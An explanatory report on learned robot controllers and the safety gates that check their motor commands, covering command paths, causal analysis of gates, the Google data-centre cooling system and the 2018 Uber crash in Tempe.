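# Learned robot controllers and the independent safety gates on their actuator commands

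## How a learned model comes to drive a robot's motors

A learned controller is a model, trained on data, whose output a robot turns into motion without a person deciding each time. For decades, engineers programmed this motion by hand as fixed paths and simple sensor rules. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) places those two kinds of control at the lowest levels of its hierarchy of methods, and broadly trained models near the top. A learned controller replaces the rules with a neural network that takes in camera images and joint measurements and outputs commands, often dozens a second, which is too many for anyone to approve one by one. Networks make mistakes, so some engineers add a gate, a component that admits, changes or refuses each command before it reaches a motor.

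When a robot arm clears a table with a person still sitting at it, a camera takes a picture, the controller computes where the gripper should go next, the motors move it there, and the camera takes another picture, which may now include a hand. This is a closed loop, because every action changes the next measurement. The loop lets the arm correct a grasp that starts slightly off-centre, but it also makes the arm's errors different from a chatbot's. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, points out that physical dynamics can amplify a fault in perception or planning before anything corrects it. For example, a glass that the arm has tipped may be on the floor by the next picture.

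### From camera image to motor current

Between the picture and the motor there are usually four layers, and each tends to run faster than the one above.

The task planner turns an instruction such as "clear the table" into a subtask such as "pick up the cup". Some robots use a separate, slow model for this. It runs about ten times a second (10 Hz) in *NebulaVLA* (2026). Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* gives 7 to 9 Hz for the first version of Helix, the humanoid model of the American company Figure. Figure's *Helix* explains the split as a way around a trade-off between models pretrained on images and text, which are general but slow, and networks that control motors, which are fast but narrow. Other developers use one network for both planning and motor control. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence and the main example here, first writes the subtask as text and then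 computes the motion for it.

Today the learned controller is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to robot motions. *FoveaVLA* (2026) gives the standard notation, $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, \ell)$. The model, with weights $\theta$, takes the observation $o_t$ (images plus the robot's own joint readings) and the instruction $\ell$, and produces a sequence of commands $A_t$. Developers commonly start from a model that already handles images and text, add a part that outputs motions, and train the combined model on recorded demonstrations of the robot doing the task.

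A trajectory controller, or in a humanoid a whole-body controller that also keeps the balance, then works out what the joints must do. On the household robots in *π0.5* (2025) this layer is about as thin as it can be. The model outputs target poses for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheeled base. Simple proportional-derivative (PD) controllers track them, with no trajectory planning or collision detection in between. In its textbook form a PD controller computes the torque for each joint as

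$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. This matters to the person at the table. The model outputs a position and never a force. If a forearm blocks the way, the gap between target and measured angle stays open, so the torque stays on, and it grows if the next target lies further along, up to whatever limit the motor has.

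The motor drive, the electronics that push current through the motor, is the lowest layer. Converting a desired torque into a current is simple in a robot with light gearing. For Solo, a small four-legged research robot, *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) gives the joint torque as $\tau = k_i\, i\, N$, where $i$ is the current, the motor constant $k_i$ is 0.025 newton-metres per ampere and the gear reduction $N$ is 9. Each ampere yields 0.225 newton-metres at the joint, so a joint that needs 0.9 newton-metres gets 4 amperes.

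Motor drives hold that current with their own control loops. In *Tripody* (2026), a robot for construction work, a velocity loop at 5 kHz computes the current the motor needs, and an inner loop at 15 kHz adjusts the voltage until the current matches. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AthenaZero*, report 4 kHz and 16 kHz for a two-armed robot that throws baseballs, and *Design and Characterization of a Unified Continuum Robot Actuation Platform* (2026) has a current loop at 20 kHz. Both of those robots receive commands from higher-level control more slowly, at 1 kHz, as does the widely used research arm described in Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. That arm accepts torques, joint targets or gripper targets.

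An actuator is any part that turns a command into force or motion, such as a motor, a brake or a valve.

Builders of real robots merge and split the upper layers as they see fit. *WB-WAM* (2026) runs a model on a Unitree G1 humanoid with dexterous hands, *HALO* (2026) uses the same humanoid to work with a person, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with learned models at every layer.

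| System | Task planner | Learned controller | Layer below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *π0.5*, household robots | same network, subtask as text | 50 Hz | PD controllers |
| *WB-WAM* | none; the instruction goes to the controller | 20 Hz | learned tracking policy at 50 Hz, motor commands at 500 Hz |
| *HALO* | path planner, once per episode | 2 Hz | whole-body policy at 50 Hz |
| Figure, Helix 02 | learned, slower than the rest | 200 Hz | learned whole-body controller at 1 kHz |

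The rates in the third column range from 2 to 200 Hz, partly because they are not all counts of the same thing. A controller that outputs 50 commands a second may run fewer than 50 times a second.

### Ten commands from one picture

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran π0.5 on a simulated Franka arm at a nominal 20 Hz, or one command every 50 milliseconds. Each command shifts and turns the gripper by a small amount. Each call to the model returns an action chunk, which is a sequence of commands that the robot executes in order. Here, a chunk contains ten commands and lasts half a second.

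The main reason for chunks is that the model is slow. On the graphics processor built into a laptop chip, a call took 343 milliseconds in the released configuration. Agarwal cut this to 177 by trimming the input and halving the number of steps the model takes to refine its output, but that is still too long to fit into 50 milliseconds. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025) adds that having fewer decision points along a movement also gives an early mistake fewer chances to build up and carry the robot into situations unlike anything in its training data.

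The later commands in a chunk are based on an old camera image. If the robot waits for each call to finish before it moves, the tenth command starts roughly 630 milliseconds after the image was taken (177 for the call, then nine steps of 50). A hand moving at one metre a second covers more than 60 centimetres in that time. A robot can compute the next chunk while it executes the current one, which removes the pause at the end of each chunk, but the commands still rely on an old image.

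Between runs of the network, the arm still uses feedback from its joint sensors. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, describes a setup in which the network runs once per chunk, but the software applies the next small movement to the arm's current measured pose at every control step. The control loop therefore uses new joint readings at 20 Hz, but not new camera images.

The same benchmark shows how much the lower layers contribute. It replayed one chunk of eight commands from a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT at two rates. The gripper travelled 4.8 centimetres at 20 Hz and 17.4 centimetres at 5 Hz, because at the slower rate the arm had four times as long to act on each command before the next arrived. This was a single chunk from a single episode, so the ratio itself means little, but the difference makes it hard to think of a command as a definite movement. Anyone checking commands for safety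 has to know what the rest of the machine will do with them.

Ten commands at 20 Hz is also a setting, which can vary between uses of π0.5. The developer's own robots take commands at 50 Hz. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), the model predicts 16 commands and the robot executes the first 8 before the next call, or 2.5 calls a second. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes 50 commands per call.

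### The command path and the gate

The command path is everything a command passes through between the model's output and the actuator. In Agarwal's simulation, the first step converts the model's numbers into a gripper velocity, and the last is a controller that moves the joints to match. A filter between these steps acts as a gate, checking each command against the arm's measured position just before execution and changing any command that would bring the arm too close to a designated object. The filter takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99 percent of steps, so it can act on all ten commands in a chunk even though the model runs less than twice a second.

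A command path can also split. In *WB-WAM*, body commands go through a learned tracking policy, while finger commands bypass it and go out directly as joint commands. A gate on the body branch would not check commands to close the hand.

A fallback controller is a simpler, separately assured controller that takes over when a gate refuses a command. It is meant to bring the robot to a safe state, a condition in which the robot can stay without endangering anyone. For the arm at the table, standing still is usually safe, but not if the arm has stopped with somebody's wrist pinned under the gripper. Reaching a safe state is harder for a humanoid, which falls over if it loses power while standing. Agarwal's system has no fallback controller. When its filter finds no acceptable correction, the software lets the model's original command through and logs the event.

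### Why nobody can approve the model in advance

No known method can prove a model of this kind safe beforehand, which would make the gate unnecessary. One obstacle is the range of possible inputs. A single colour image at 1280 × 720 pixels, the camera setting in *Robot Control Stack* (2025), holds about 2.8 million numbers, and π0.5 uses three camera views on its developer's robots to compute a motion. Another obstacle is the lack of a complete specification to prove the model against. The instruction "Clear the table", for example, includes nothing about the wine glass. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, π0.5 without the filter completed 63 percent of its tasks but disturbed an object it should have left alone in 66 percent of episodes. A shift of one millimetre counted as a disturbance, but when disturbances were instead measured by recorded contacts between robot and object, the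 figure was still 54 percent. The model also keeps changing. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues retrained π0.5 after each of three rounds of data collection within about two weeks at a Siemens factory, so a proof about the first set of weights would not have applied to the third. Testing helps, but the amount needed to show a very low accident rate soon becomes impractical.

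### Where learned controllers work now

The Siemens trial illustrates the current state of the field well, partly because the team published its failures. Two industrial arms in Erlangen, Germany, had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and push it into a cardboard box so that the lid would close flat. The learned model was at the second layer, above arms that take commands at 500 Hz. After 2,535 recorded episodes, about ten hours of data, the success rate was still lower than Zhu and colleagues had hoped. In 65 percent of the failed episodes, the contents of the bag ended up on top of the product.

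Chinese factories have deployed more robots. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* cites the market researcher IDC's count of nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. That count includes every humanoid sold, regardless of its software or use. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes factory robots that do one repetitive task at one station, such as separating pieces of fabric for sewing machines or tapping holes in seat-belt parts. The maker of the fabric robot claims a 97 percent success rate for one product and one type of cloth.

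City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that Kuavo humanoids in a wheel-bearing plant have handled more than 60,000 parts over about 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98 percent. At that rate, up to about 1,200 attempts could have failed, most of them presumably harmless because the robots only load and unload parts. The robots needed some 15,000 rounds of grasping practice to reach this rate, and operators still have to refine the training data because of oil stains and changing light on the factory floor. The success rate does not measure how much of the motion a learned model commands and how much a conventional program does.

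Kube and colleagues rated 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with a language model's help, and found that even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. They call the field's industrial maturity "limited and uneven".

In humanoids, learned models have moved down a layer. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes a network that controls the whole body at 50 Hz over a motor interface at 500 Hz. Figure's Helix 02 goes lower still. Its bottom network outputs actuator commands 1,000 times a second and, by the company's account, replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination. Motor current loops run at least ten times faster, so a motor drive presumably remains underneath, but very little hand-written control is left above it. Figure's evidence is a four-minute video in which the robot unloads and reloads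 a dishwasher without human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there are no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took, and that the dishes are plastic.

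## When the model is the cause of a command

π0.5 plainly moves the arm, since it has only simple joint controllers below it. Other command paths are harder to judge. A program may compute the grasp from a model's estimate of the cup's position, or a speed limit may cut the model's command to a third of its value. One way to find out what the model contributes is to change its output, leave the world and every other component as they were, and see whether the actuator command changes before anyone else makes a decision.

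Watching the robot is not enough to establish that a model causes its motor commands. Suppose engineers run a new model alongside an old controller and send the new model's output only to a log file. The output may closely match the motor commands because both depend on the same camera images, but replacing it with random numbers would not affect the motors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the similar example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms even though moving the dial by hand does not cause one.

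### Replacing one output

The idea behind this test comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes a system with structural equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an intervention as replacing one variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

On a command path, let $m$ be the model's output, $b$ everything else at that instant (the arm's pose, the obstacles, the settings of other components) and $c = F(m, b)$ the actuator command. The effect of outputting $m$ rather than $m'$ is

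$$F(m, b) - F(m', b)$$

and the output is a cause of the command if some alternative $m'$ makes this difference non-zero. In a PD controller, for example, shifting the target angle by $\Delta$ changes the torque by $K_p \Delta$. With a gain of 100 newton-metres per radian, a shift of 0.05 radians adds 5 newton-metres, whatever the joint was doing before. Once the motor is at its torque limit, pushing the target further adds nothing, so a model can lose its influence over a joint in the middle of a movement.

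Intervention experiments are convenient to run on a robot because software can overwrite a message between two programs. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for an intervention is that it must affect the outcome only through the variable it changes. On a robot, a replacement message is most likely to break this condition by changing the timing. The LIBERO-RIG replay showed that the same commands can move the gripper further when they arrive more slowly, so a replacement that also delays the message could change the motion through the delay alone.

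After an accident, investigators want to know whether one particular output caused one particular command. Philosophers call this actual causation. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, defined it with structural equations, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified the definition. In the simplified version, the event $X = x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

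1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ happened.
2. For some other value $x'$, and some set of other variables $W$ frozen at the values $w$ that they actually had, setting $X$ to $x'$ would have prevented $\varphi$. In symbols, $[X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$ is true.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions.

If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the "but-for" test from law, which is met if the command would have been different but for the model's output. Halpern proves that anything that passes this test is a cause under the original definition, its 2005 revision and his own. Beckers writes in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) that these definitions are by far the most influential, although dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account.

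*Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) applies the Halpern-Pearl definition to machines with learned components. Halpern and Pearl's own examples involve forest fires and children throwing rocks, not speed limits on robots. This report applies their definitions to reach the verdicts below on gates and command paths, and to split the test into three questions.

### How much of the command the model can move

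Whether a model is the cause of a command depends on whether its output reaches the actuator automatically, how much the output can change the command, and whether a person with the information and time to refuse makes a decision in between. Only the second of these needs a number, which is given by the model's control authority, the range of commands that $F(m, b)$ covers as $m$ takes every value the model could output. In the examples that follow, the output reaches the actuator automatically and no person makes a decision in between.

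A model that only does perception can still cause motor commands, and therefore harm. For example, if a model estimates the position of a cup and a conventional program computes the grasp from it, a three-centimetre shift in the estimate moves the gripper three centimetres to the side. How much the model can affect the robot's movement depends on the program. If the program rejects any position outside a small tray, the model can only send the gripper to the tray. But if a mobile robot brakes only when a perception model detects a person, it won't brake for a person the model misses.

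A model that picks a goal or skill might choose among "pick up the cup", "wipe the table" and "wait", with a conventional program carrying out each one. The model has only three outputs, but each starts seconds of motion, and wiping the table is a bad choice while the cup is full. This design lets engineers test every skill in advance, which they cannot do with every possible sequence of joint angles.

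A third kind of model adds a correction to a classical controller. If $c_0$ is the classical command and the software limits the correction to $\pm\delta$, the total is

$$c = c_0 + \max(-\delta, \min(m, \delta))$$

With $c_0$ at 0.20 metres a second and $\delta$ at 0.05, the arm moves at between 0.15 and 0.25 metres a second whatever the network outputs, so the model cannot stop or reverse it. The model can still move the arm off course, because an extra 0.05 metres a second adds up to ten centimetres in two seconds unless the classical controller detects and corrects the drift.

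A model that outputs joint targets has the widest authority because it can send the arm to any pose within reach, at any speed the lower layers allow. Limiting that authority is a large part of a gate's purpose.

### A request for 0.8 metres a second

Suppose the model outputs a velocity of 0.8 metres a second towards a shelf, and a gate caps the speed at 0.25 without changing the direction. If $r$ is the speed that the model requests, the arm moves at

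$$c = \min(r,\ 0.25)$$

In this case, the cap determines how fast the arm moves, but the model determines which way. Changing the requested speed to 0.6 has no effect, although changing it to 0.1 slows the arm to 0.1. Pointing the requested velocity left moves the arm left, which no cap setting above zero can do.

Under all three formal definitions, the request for 0.8 and the cap are both causes of "the arm moves at exactly 0.25". The request passes the but-for test because a request for 0.1 would have produced a different speed. The cap passes because a cap of 0.5 would have let the arm move at 0.5. The summary above is a good one for an engineer, but it doesn't quite match these definitions.

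Halpern and Pearl extend their definition to statements of the form "this rather than that", which can distinguish the effects of the request from those of the cap. Requesting 0.8 rather than 0.1 made the arm move at 0.25, but requesting 0.8 rather than 0.6 made no difference. They also discuss a forest that would have burned in May if heavy rain in April had not delayed the fire until June. The rain was a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but not of there being a fire. Similarly, installing the cap caused the arm to move at 0.25 rather than 0.8, but did not cause it to move.

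An engineer who only replaces 0.8 with 0.6 may see no change and wrongly conclude that the model has no influence on the speed. The test needs a range of alternatives, including some well below the cap.

Changing one component at a time can fail to find a cause, even when each is tested over its full range. Suppose a person steps in front of the arm, the model outputs zero, and the gate lowers its cap to zero at the same instant. The stop is overdetermined, because raising only the model's request to 0.8, or only the cap to 0.25, would not move the arm, but raising both would. Under the two older definitions, the model's output and the cap are each a cause of the stop. Under Halpern's 2015 version, they are a cause jointly, and each is part of it. An assessment of the gate should not count such a stop as an accident that the gate prevented.

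Harm can have the same structure. If a robot's base carries the gripper towards a vase at 60 millimetres a second while its arm extends at 100, the gripper approaches the vase at 160. If the vase breaks at 120 or more, the base and the arm are both but-for causes. If it breaks at 80 or more, only the arm is, because the arm would have broken the vase alone and the base would not. If it breaks at 50 or more, either motion alone was enough, so the case is overdetermined. Halpern uses the same numbers for two companies that dump pollutant into a river and kill the fish.

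A fallback controller can also cause the but-for test to miss the model's contribution. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) state the usual rule for a gated model in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*: the robot executes the model's command if the gate admits it, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Suppose the arm is so close to a wall that the gate would admit only full braking, and the model outputs full braking. Any other output would have triggered the fallback, which would have braked just as hard. Because the motors would have received the same command either way, the model does not count as a cause under the but-for test, even though the command they received came from the model.

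In the standard version of this puzzle, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The 2015 definition solves the puzzle by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would then survive, so her throw was a cause. Similarly, if the robot's fallback stays inactive, as it actually was, and the model's braking command is removed, no braking command arrives. The model's output was therefore a cause of the braking.

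### A gate that fails to stop the robot

A gate can also contribute to an accident by doing nothing. Suppose Agarwal's filter finds no acceptable correction, lets the model's command through, and the arm hits a glass. The model's command is a cause of the contact, and so is the filter's inaction if blocking the command would have prevented the contact. Halpern and Pearl apply the same reasoning to a doctor who forgets to give a patient his medicine.

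Some philosophers disagree. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls causal process theories, a cause must connect to its effect through a continuous physical process that transfers something like energy or momentum. A gate that does not intervene transfers nothing to the glass, so under these theories it did not cause the contact. The interventionist answer is more useful for safety engineering because it identifies the parts whose repair would have prevented the accident. It also counts a smear of dirt on a sensor window as a cause if the dirt kept the gate from detecting the glass and preventing the contact, even though the dirt never touched the glass.

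If omissions count as causes, an event has too many of them. One cause of the robot's command would be that nobody in the building unplugged the robot. Halpern and Pearl discuss a plant that dies because Billy broke his promise to water it, although it would also have lived if Vladimir Putin had watered it. They propose leaving far-fetched possibilities out of the causal model and requiring whoever builds the model to defend what it includes.

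Analysis of a gate naturally starts with the list of hazards it is supposed to handle, but that list can be disputed. Agarwal's filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. If the elbow knocks over the glass, the filter has still worked as designed. Whether its inaction was a cause depends on whether a filter that also guards the elbow counts as one of the alternatives. The filter already handles three parts of the arm by adding constraints, so it seems hard to dismiss adding a fourth as far-fetched.

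### What feedback adds

So far the test has held the world fixed, which makes sense for a single instant. Over a whole movement, the model's commands change the world, which changes the model's next input. The basic definitions do not allow such loops among variables, but Halpern and Pearl point out that time-stamping the variables removes them. The command at step 1 affects the camera image at step 2, which affects the command at step 2, and no variable affects an earlier one.

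Agarwal's model outputs commands in chunks of ten, and at 20 Hz each chunk takes half a second to run. Replacing one output therefore changes all ten commands, and the model cannot revise them in response to what the camera records during that time. A person who notices a problem at the end of the third command has 350 milliseconds before the other seven finish. The filter can still adjust during a chunk, because it updates its estimate of the obstacle's position every five steps.

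Feedback matters most when the model makes mistakes. Many learned controllers come from behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded demonstrations. If the model strays from what the demonstrator would have done, it may reach a situation that the demonstrations do not contain, where it is likelier to err again. A result usually credited to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) limits how bad this can get. Let the task last $H$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that, in situations the expert would have reached, the model departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step $t$ spoils all $H - t + 1$ remaining steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

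$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon H^2$$

A ten-second task at 20 Hz has $H = 200$ steps. With one mistake per thousand steps, the sum comes to about 20 spoiled steps, compared with 0.2 if the model recovered immediately after each mistake.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) extends this bound to tasks with no fixed end and shows that, in the worst case, behaviour cloning cannot avoid quadratic growth. The DAgger algorithm lets the learner ask the expert what to do in the situations it actually gets into. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, with a finite set of states, even this cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

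Many experiments have nevertheless found that DAgger and similar methods work better than plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions against attributing this to task length, because the experiments typically do not isolate the effect of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) has a more worrying result for robots. Joint targets and velocities are continuous, and a copied velocity is nearly always slightly off. The paper shows that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the system may be unstable without feedback. Longer demonstrations do not remove the problem. If each step multiplied an error by 1.1, for example, the error would be 2.6 times as large after ten steps and about 117 times as large after fifty.

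All of these are worst cases. Feedback also lets an arm correct small errors, and developers can encourage this by adding noise while they record demonstrations, so that the data include recoveries. A humanoid that must balance has less room for error than an arm bolted to a table. For both, a test that replaces a single command and measures only the next motor current will understate the model's effect, because a collision may come two seconds later, after forty commands that each looked reasonable given the preceding camera image.

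### Cause and blame

Identifying the cause of a command does not settle who is at fault. Halpern and Pearl note that courts often need to establish "cause in fact" to determine responsibility, but a worn gear can be a cause in fact without being responsible. Moral and legal responsibility falls on people and organisations, and depends on what they knew, what they could have done and what duties they had. The cap in the example above is a cause of the arm's speed, but the engineer who set it has done nothing wrong unless 0.25 metres a second was too fast for that workplace. A person also decided, long before any accident, to let a command through when a filter finds no solution.

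Someone can also be to blame when their contribution was not a cause. In the version of the vase example where the vase breaks at 80 millimetres a second, the base made no difference to the outcome. Halpern observes that in the matching river case, the aim in law is typically to hold the smaller polluter to be a contributor too. He suggests a separate measure for this, the degree of blame, which accounts for each party's uncertainty about what the other would do. By this measure, a team that programmed the base to approach at 60 millimetres a second without knowing how fast the arm would extend could carry some blame, even though the arm alone would have broken the vase.

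Companies in a dispute will also disagree about the causal model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective, because they depend on which variables the modeler chose to include. The maker of a learned controller can present an analysis in which the gate should have covered the elbow, and the maker of the gate can present one in which no such gate was available. Each side will get the verdict it wants from its equations, so the argument has to be about which set of alternatives was realistic.

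## How commanding differs from advising a human operator

In an advisory system, the model gives a recommendation that has no effect until a person acts on it. The model in the table-clearing arm could work this way, displaying "move the cup ten centimetres to the left" on a screen and leaving a person to steer the arm by hand. A learned controller sends much the same output to the motors, so the cup moves even if nobody is in the room. Under the interventional test, replacing the controller's output changes the motor command at once, whereas replacing the advice changes nothing at the motors until a person acts.

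Commands are also harder for a person to check than advice. An operator who gets the advice about the cup can see that it is full and lift it more carefully than the model suggested. But a controller's commands are a stream of small shifts and rotations of the gripper. These are hard to judge even with unlimited time, because how far the gripper travels also depends on the layers below and on how fast the commands arrive.

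### 72,000 commands an hour

A learned controller running at 20 Hz outputs 72,000 commands an hour. A person who reviews one command every ten seconds can check 360 an hour, or 0.5 percent. Reviewing action chunks of ten commands at the same pace would raise the share to 5 percent. If the robot had to wait for approval of each chunk, it would move for half a second, then stand still for ten seconds, and would take 21 minutes to complete one minute of motion.

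A person can watch the robot rather than the commands, and stop it if something looks wrong. This is much less work, but the robot carries on if the supervisor doesn't respond, whereas nothing happens when an advisory system gets no response. An observer also can't tell whether a supervisor who didn't respond approved of the movement or wasn't paying attention.

### Google's cooling: from advice to control

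Google took people out of the decision for a system that acts only once every five minutes, so speed is not the only reason for doing so.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a model that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling, and DeepMind announced a cut of the same size in the cooling bill.

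The operators learned some new practices from the model, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. They also told the developers that implementing its recommendations took too much effort and supervision (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*). Twelve decisions an hour leave plenty of time to read each one, so the bottleneck was presumably implementing them. In August 2018, Google announced that the model was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

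That change brought new safeguards, because an outage in a data centre takes down services that many people use. Gasparik and colleagues list eight. The model estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the rest against safety limits that the operators wrote. When the chosen action arrives from the cloud, the building's local control system acts as a gate, checking the action again against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any moment, and the building then returns to its conventional rules, which serve as a fallback controller.

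The developers also confined the model to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Savings rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. This is below the advisory version's 40 percent, as expected with a narrower range, although the two figures may not share a baseline.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, published far more detail about a similar algorithm in two commercial buildings. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the measured results of its own actions, in this case the energy that the cooling plant used. Every five minutes, the software samples 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy fixed rules about what the equipment may do. Several neural networks then predict what each combination would do to energy use and to 24 measurements, such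 as water temperatures, that have to stay within limits. For an upper limit $u$, the software keeps an action $a$ only if

$$\mu(a) + \alpha\,\sigma(a) \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ is how much they disagree, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit is 8 degrees, the average prediction is 7.6, the disagreement is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 2. The sum is 8.2, so the software drops the action even though the prediction itself is within the limit. Of the actions that remain, it usually picks the one with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use.

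This filter is only as reliable as its predictions, so Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 rules about the settings themselves, but not the 24 limits on future measurements. The building's management system therefore also checks each action and can change it before it reaches the equipment. If the model finds no safe action, it returns control to the conventional program, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In that situation, Agarwal's filter for robot arms lets the model's command through.

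Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the model and the conventional program for three months at each site. Energy use was 9 percent lower under the model at a university and 13 percent lower in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits, partly because people had set some limits too tightly.

The same paper calls the model's outputs "setpoint recommendations", but the management system accepts them automatically, so they are commands. The word "recommendation" in a product description is therefore not enough to show that a human makes the decision.

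The trials in these two buildings still seem to be the main public evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* relies on them for commercial cooling and notes that they were field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe the algorithm there as similar to their own. Whether or not that algorithm counts as reinforcement learning, a learned model chose the data centres' settings.

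### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

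Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. One reason Volvo and Uber gave was that their radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The other was that the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent it braking commands, which is a problem with the command path to a shared actuator.

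Uber's own system also restricted emergency braking. Its designers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and did not alert the operator. After that second, if braking as hard as its limits allowed would prevent the collision altogether, the software did so. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

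| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has been looking down for about 0.4 seconds |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; each switch discards the record of her movement | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; suppresses braking, with no alert | Looking down |
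| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour |

The car travelled about 19 metres during the second in which the system suppressed braking. The alert then left the operator 0.2 seconds to react before impact. About 19 minutes earlier on the same drive, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. That is a single measurement, made when there was no danger, and she might have reacted faster in an emergency. But she is very unlikely to have reacted fifteen times faster, as 0.2 seconds would have required.

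The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

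Volvo simulated what its own emergency braking would have done, with 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. It missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom later repeated the situation on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

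Uber later changed the frequency of its radars and kept Volvo's braking active alongside its own system, so the incompatibility between the two systems was fixable. It also phased out the one-second suppression, put a second operator back in the car, and installed a camera system that alerts the driver after they look away from the road for several seconds.

### When a person is a real gate

On paper, the car in Tempe had a human safeguard with full authority to override the computer. A person in this position is a real gate only if they would notice a mistake by the model, using at least some information from other sources, and refuse or stop the movement before it did harm.

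People are bad at noticing an automated system's errors. They tend to monitor the system less closely than they should, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and aviation crashes, and the NTSB identified it as a cause of a passenger ship's grounding. It gets worse as the automation improves, because people who rarely see a failure are less likely to detect one. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving. Halving a robot model's error rate may therefore reduce accidents by less than half if a supervisor has to catch the remaining errors.

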